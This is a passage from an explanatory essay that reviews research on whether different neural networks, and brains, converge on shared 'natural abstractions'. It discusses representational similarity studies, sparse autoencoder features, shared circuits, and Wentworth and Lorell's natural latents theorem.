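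Chemistry is a more direct test of Wentworth's idea because the structure in the data comes largely from physics. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some read molecules as strings of characters, some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others process proteins or ordinary language. The representations of string models and atom-position models were more alike than those of any vision and language models in Huh and colleagues' study. As models of materials got better at predicting energy, their representations moved closer to those of the best model. Across very different architectures, the representations had only about five effective dimensions for small molecules and eight to ten for materials. One contributor to an alignment forum cited the study as useful evidence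 for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

The study mainly used a neighbourhood measure, the kind that survived recalibration, and it compared only final hidden layers, so no search over layers inflated the scores. Two of its other findings are less favourable. On familiar materials, different architectures trained on the same data were more alike than one architecture trained on different data. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models performed poorly but had very similar representations, which lacked important chemical information. Networks can therefore agree because they have all missed the same things, so agreement is evidence of a good shared summary only when the networks are also accurate. Accurate networks do not always agree, either. Edamadaka and colleagues found that MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but was not closely aligned with the other strong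 models.

### Shared features

All of this evidence concerns geometry, and networks can have identical geometry without sharing any features. In the earlier gear example, suppose the second network's blends are $(\omega+T)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\omega-T)/\sqrt{2}$. Its representation is then a rotated and reflected copy of the first network's, so every distance and every neighbour is the same. We therefore couldn't tell from a perfect score whether networks track speed and temperature separately, as sub-claim 1b requires.

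*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that alignment measures typically ignore rotations, while methods that extract features assume sparsity, meaning that each input involves only a few features. Finding features requires this further assumption because it singles out particular directions.

Individual neurons are the simplest candidates for universal features. *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in different vision models and are more numerous in larger and better ones. But *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal across GPT-2 models with different random starting weights. Many neurons are polysemantic, so this figure may be low only because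 the neuron is the wrong unit to compare.

Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained on the activations of the network being studied. The encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder assigns a direction to each entry in the list and adds up the directions of the nonzero entries to rebuild the original activations. Each entry is a candidate feature.

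Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoder features to compare language models. They ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation, pairs whose most activating words had nothing in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. About 20 per cent of the pairs typically remained.

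They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly. One measure, SVCCA, uses linear transformations to align the two sets of directions. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave 0.195 against 0.0004. Some groups of related features matched especially well. Features for emotions in two small Pythia models scored 0.83, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs, but features for countries in two generations of Gemma scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

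Given the baselines, these matches are very unlikely to be accidental. But the result mostly concerns the geometry of a selected minority of features, and all the models compared used the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. Correlated activations also don't meet the standard in *Zoom In*, which required researchers to show that the features themselves are the same. Lan and colleagues describe their features as "weakly universal", and found that a notable fraction appeared in only one autoencoder.

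Some of those differences may come from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders for Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the Pythia features still appeared in only one autoencoder. Many of these had clear meanings, so they were not simply noise.

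The amount of overlap depends on the method and the amount of training data. Paulo and Belrose found that an older autoencoder design, with ReLU activations, was more stable, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders had reported over 90 per cent agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens could rebuild activations nearly as well, but only 2 per cent of its features strictly matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

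This instability weakens the test in both directions. If two autoencoders trained on the same network can find different features, then finding different features in two networks does not show that the networks differ. Agreement is also less convincing, because autoencoders with the same design and sparsity constraint may divide up different networks in similar ways. A shared random seed may also increase agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in the public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, and suspected that this explained why another group had been able to match features between layers. A fair test would compare the match rate between networks with the match rate between seeds on a single network, using the same criteria for both.

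The unstable features may still reflect something stable. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the features that vary between seeds are clustered in small subspaces that stay the same. An autoencoder might, for example, reliably find the same plane but choose different axes within it. That would support shared geometry but count against sub-claim 1b, at least for those features.

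### Shared circuits

Early evidence on circuits in language models concerned recurring attention heads, the separate units that perform a transformer's attention. *Successor Heads* (2023) found heads that map a term in a sequence to the next, such as Monday to Tuesday, in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. This supports a weak form of universality, but a recurring head is only one part of a circuit. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) criticises studying single heads without checking whether they are representative, and argues for comparing heads across training seeds.

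Two later studies compared larger parts of the computation, with apparently opposite results. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters decide which of two numbers is larger. Models in the Qwen family used very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads wrote the relevant signal. In other families, the information emerged much earlier and was spread over many components. This is evidence that circuits are shared within one family but not across families. The agreement within Qwen is the less surprising result, since models in a family usually have similar designs and training.

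Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, studied pairs of large vision models. They trained a single set of sparse features across the layers of both models, then found the circuit each model used to recognise a given class, such as rabbits. The two circuits typically shared a few hundred features, which were enough to produce 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in both models.

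This is the strongest evidence here for shared features that serve the same function, and it offers some support for shared circuits. One method learned the features for both models together, so it may have favoured features that suited both. But Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to the other without further training the second, which would be hard to explain if the common features were only an artefact of that method.

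Each pair of models also shared hundreds of features that only one model's circuit used to recognise the class. Features can therefore be universal even when circuits are not, which may explain much of the contrast with the number-comparison study. That study examined where in the network a signal arises and which components carry it. Two networks could differ in these respects and still use many of the same features.

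## Does agreement among networks show that their abstractions are natural?

If the world determines certain concepts, networks that learn from it should share them. But networks could also agree because people produced all their training data, because their architectures are similar, or because they learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. The conditions under which agreement should end depend on which explanation is right.

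| If networks agree because of | Agreement should fail between systems that |
|---|---|
| human-made data | learn about the same things from data that people did not select |
| similar architectures | have very different designs |
| the same training method | learn in different ways or for different purposes |
| the structure of the world | live in different environments, or are too limited to need the same concepts |

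Most of the networks that researchers have compared have related architectures and were trained on human-made data with the same method, so we would expect them to agree under every explanation in the table.

### Data, architecture and training

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these explanations in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They ran 162 vision models on the same 22,248 photographs of objects and measured how similarly each model represented every pair of photographs. They broke each model's pattern of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. For example, one dimension might give high weights to animals and another to anything red. To measure a dimension's universality, they paired each model's dimensions one to one with every other model's and averaged how well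 the dimension matched its partners. A score of 0 means the matches were no better than chance, and 1 means they were perfect.

The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even repeated analyses of a single model typically matched at only 0.84, so a score of 1 was not achievable. Untrained networks scored close to 0, which shows that the agreement comes from learning.

Among 64 models trained on the same photographs for the same task, architecture had no significant effect on universality, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Larger and more accurate models did not score higher either, which is surprising under the Platonic representation hypothesis that better networks are converging on one model of reality. The training task mattered more than architecture. The type of task explained about 60 per cent of the variation in universality among 23 networks that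 shared an architecture and training photographs, and networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest.

The results for training data were mixed. Seven models with the same architecture and objective but trained on different collections of web images had unusually similar scores. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10.

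Mahner and colleagues concluded that no single factor accounts for universality, which is fair for the factors they varied. But people took the photographs, and all the trained networks used gradient descent, so the study could not test whether universality depends on either.

An OpenAI employee whom Willison (2024) quoted on his blog gave a strong version of the data explanation, claiming that with enough weights and training time, almost every model trained on the same dataset "converges to the same point". Wentworth could accept this, because models would learn the structure of the world from a good enough dataset. The disagreement is over what happens when models are trained on different datasets.

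Combining more datasets may not settle whether the networks' shared abstractions are natural. Cameras record the wavelengths that people can see, medical scans follow the categories of human medicine, and people choose what to photograph and write about. A network trained on all available data would still learn about the world as people measure it. One experimenter replied to this argument on LessWrong with informal results from networks that learned from which things occur close together in time. Shuffling the order removed 95 per cent of the signal, and the same approach found structure in gene-expression data. These results suggest that the networks learned more than human habits of selection, but they are not evidence that different networks would learn the same concepts.

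### Would very different minds agree?

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that systems agree to the extent that they operate under similar constraints. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world it can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet but not red. A network also has an Umwelt, determined by its data, architecture and objective. Today's vision models all have one somewhat like a human's, because they learn from photographs taken by people, often to apply labels chosen by people, and some of their designs were inspired by human vision.

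On this view, differences between systems are often useful adaptations rather than failures to reach a single best model of the world. That is a good objection to the Platonic representation hypothesis, but a weaker one to Wentworth's hypothesis, which allows a bee and a person to learn different subsets of the natural abstractions. Bosch and colleagues disagree with Wentworth mainly about what would happen if the bee became more capable. They predict that more brain capacity and data would not give it human representations.

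The LessWrong post *Abstractions are not Natural* makes a similar argument using a game. Agents A and B each control a grid of 36 black or white pixels. They see the grid the same way, and both must use short programs. A earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and B for making the outer rim white and the middle black. A therefore has a use for the concept "top half", and B for "outer rim", but neither needs the other's. The post concludes that systems will share abstractions only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, which reduces the hypothesis nearly to the claim that identical systems think alike.

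A defender of the hypothesis replied that agents need to share only their environment. Different senses make agreement harder but do not prevent it. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. Differences in goals should not matter much either once agents can pursue many kinds of goal. If such agents failed to agree, the hypothesis would be false. An agent could manage without natural abstractions, but it might need exponentially more computation or data. Another reader added that if A and B played on the same board, A would have to learn "outer rim" to predict what B would do.

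This reply makes the hypothesis easier to test, but it also weakens the existing evidence. The defender accepted that narrow or weak agents learn only some of the natural abstractions, and that similar senses and goals push them towards the same ones. Two image classifiers would then share abstractions partly because they take similar inputs and are trained for similar tasks.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a position between the two camps, using an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast, but their shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same water but look quite different. Likewise, learners under similar pressures might share abstractions that still depend on some detail of how those learners are built.

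One reader objected that the most important pressures, to predict well and to use little time and memory, apply to practically any mind. If those pressures are enough for convergence, the post's position is nearly the same as Wentworth's. But his hypothesis loses most of its appeal for alignment if minds must also share an architecture or goals to converge.

### Features that networks share and people do not

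Networks can agree on features that people do not perceive. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs very slightly so that a classifier would mistake, for example, a dog for a cat. They labelled the altered dog "cat" and trained a new network on a large collection of such pictures. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network learned to classify ordinary, correctly labelled photographs fairly well. The faint patterns added to the photographs must therefore carry real information about the categories, and networks with other architectures could use them too.

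This is convergence without human-compatibility. It also fits the data explanation, since the patterns might be peculiar to the way people collected those photographs.

Texture is a more familiar example. Many classifiers trained on ImageNet relied on texture where people rely on shape, and tended to classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* replied in 2021 that such networks were still in Olah's "valley of confused abstractions". It also attributed the problem to their data, since people learn from moving, three-dimensional scenes and these networks were trained only on still pictures. The post therefore expected networks trained on video to rely more on shape, but doubted that adding more data of the same kind would remove the hidden features.

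Bosch and colleagues report that most conventionally trained vision models are still biased towards texture, and that better performance does not necessarily make a model more like the brain. Changing how networks learn has worked better. Bosch and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Lu and colleagues obtained shape-based vision by training networks on images that imitated the development of human eyesight.

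*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes another successful change. Fort and colleagues gave classifiers several versions of each image at different resolutions and required consistent answers. Altered images could still fool these networks, but the alterations now made sense to people. One turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes.

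These fixes count against the simplest version of the valley, in which greater ability alone brings a network's concepts closer to ours. They suggest that ordinary networks can learn human-like visual concepts, but only under particular conditions. A developmental version of the valley may still be right. In *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Li, Henderson and colleagues propose that networks which fail to behave like people may resemble earlier stages of human development or evolution. They compared over 200 networks with macaques, children and adults in the United States, and the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia.

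### Comparisons with brains and human judgements

Brains are useful for testing the rival explanations because they were not trained on ImageNet or by gradient descent. Researchers can also check whether animals share a feature first noticed in an artificial network, which is the test Olah's group had in mind. High-low frequency detectors were an obvious candidate.

Ding and colleagues later found something similar in the primary visual cortex of mice. Some neurons respond to a fixed pattern in one part of the image patch they cover and to a texture in the other part, regardless of exactly where the texture's light and dark areas fall. In the natural images that excite these neurons most, the boundary between the two parts tends to follow object edges where finer detail meets coarser detail. The neurons don't match the artificial detectors exactly, but the finding largely supports the prediction.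 It is evidence of convergence on an early visual feature, though not of human-compatibility.

Chen and Bonner (2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with fMRI scans of human brain activity. The dimensions that best matched the brain were those that recurred across networks with different architectures and tasks. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. One LessWrong contributor called this some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

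Mahner and colleagues then showed volunteers the 64 photographs with the highest weights on a dimension and asked what the photographs had in common. The volunteers could not interpret 78 per cent of the dimensions with low universality, compared with 4 per cent of those with high universality. Of the high-universality dimensions, 80 per cent grouped photographs at least partly by meaning, for example as animals or food.

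Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects (a correlation of 0.74), and at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). To check that the universal dimensions were responsible, Mahner and colleagues divided each model's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted 42 per cent of people's choices and the other half 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

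This is the best evidence here that convergence and human-compatibility go together, but it warrants caution. The difference between 42 and 37 per cent is small. The photographs showed everyday objects from 1,854 categories that people already have names for, so a concept with no human equivalent had little chance to appear. Removing a less universal dimension also changed a model's pattern of similarities about as much as removing a universal one, so the less universal dimensions are not negligible. Nor are they noise just because people could not interpret them, as the hidden features of 2019 showed.

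In another experiment, training nine models to match human similarity judgements made eight of them more universal. This may be because people and networks are approaching the same natural concepts. It may also be because most of the 162 models do tasks that people find useful, so training a model to match human judgements makes it more typical of the group.

Like other comparisons of geometry, the method cannot show whether the set of abstractions is roughly discrete (sub-claim 1b). Its dimensions come from the requirement that no weight be negative, so they need not be the directions that the network uses.

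### What Wentworth's theory predicts

Wentworth's own theory is more specific about what networks should agree on. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider an agent that explains its observations with a latent, a variable it does not observe directly. Call the latent $\Lambda$ and two parts of the observations $X_1$ and $X_2$. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that it accounts for everything the parts have to do with each other, so that they are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

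$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Redundancy means that either part is enough to work out the latent:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Suppose all the tiles in a bag are the same color, either red or blue, and each has a random number printed on it. Someone draws two.

| Possible latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes |
| Colour and the number on tile 1 | yes | no, tile 2 does not reveal the number |
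| No information at all | no, the colours still match | yes |

Only the colour is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's physical example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Widely separated regions have the same temperature, so measuring any one of them is enough to find it, and their molecular details are independent once the temperature is known.

Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation, but the two latents may differ. Alice is guaranteed to be able to compute her latent from Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

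In the tile example, suppose Alice uses the colour as her latent. She can read it off either tile, so the tiles have it in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything the tiles have in common, so it must determine the colour. Now suppose Alice uses both the colour and the number on tile 1. Bob could use the whole of tile 2 as his latent, which satisfies mediation trivially, but Alice could not recover the number on tile 1 from it. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other. The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only nearly true.

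For neural networks, this suggests that they should agree mainly on information that is redundant across parts of the input and explains how those parts are related, and that they could differ on the rest. But the theorem does not guarantee that a natural latent exists, and often none does. It also assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation, which an image classifier's features need not do.

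Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected in their 2023 review that information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. A strongly encrypted message may determine the original and still be useless to anyone without the key. Similarly, two networks could hold the same latent in forms that nobody could translate between in practice.

The other problem is how to divide the world into parts. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists may equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the redundancy can disappear. Wentworth replied that physical locality provides a strongly preferred way to divide the world, because nearby parts interact directly and distant ones do not. The reviewers were not convinced, since the centre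 of mass seems a reasonable variable.

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studied whether two systems that predict an environment in nearly the same way must have similar internal structure. The systems are transducers, which have hidden states that change as they receive actions and produce outputs. Unrestricted transducers can differ internally, and some simple behaviours have implementations with no approximate mapping between them. The smallest possible linear transducers usually do have similar structure. If their behaviour is close enough to a given target, they all map onto a common model, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Good prediction therefore ensures similar internal structure only if the systems also represent the world in a suitably restricted way.

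### The missing tests

Wentworth began developing this theory partly to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that there had been no major experiments almost two years after he announced the project, although several times in 2021 he had expected to run some soon. They thought ordinary research on the insides of networks was already making progress on the question, and were unsure whether the theory had brought a test any closer.

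Wentworth answered that he had run some fairly simple checks the previous summer on networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. He was trying to find the right theory quickly, not to convince others. He said he already had a good deal of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that for the details he had not worked out, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. That is a reasonable way to choose research, but it gives other people little reason to share his confidence.

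The larger studies since then have mostly tested whether networks agree. Mahner and colleagues did not measure whether the shared information satisfies mediation and redundancy, and neither did Edamadaka and colleagues in their work on molecules. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that networks converge, but their own numerical example is about a biased coin.

In the experiments closest to the theory, which Cifuentes cites, researchers found signs that networks' activations encode the states of an ideal predictor of their data. He suggests repeating them to look for the smallest linear model. A direct test of natural latents could use a system that physicists understand, such as a grid of interacting magnets. Researchers would find the summaries that satisfy both conditions, train a variety of networks to predict the system, and check whether the networks agree on those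 summaries more than on other information equally useful for the task.
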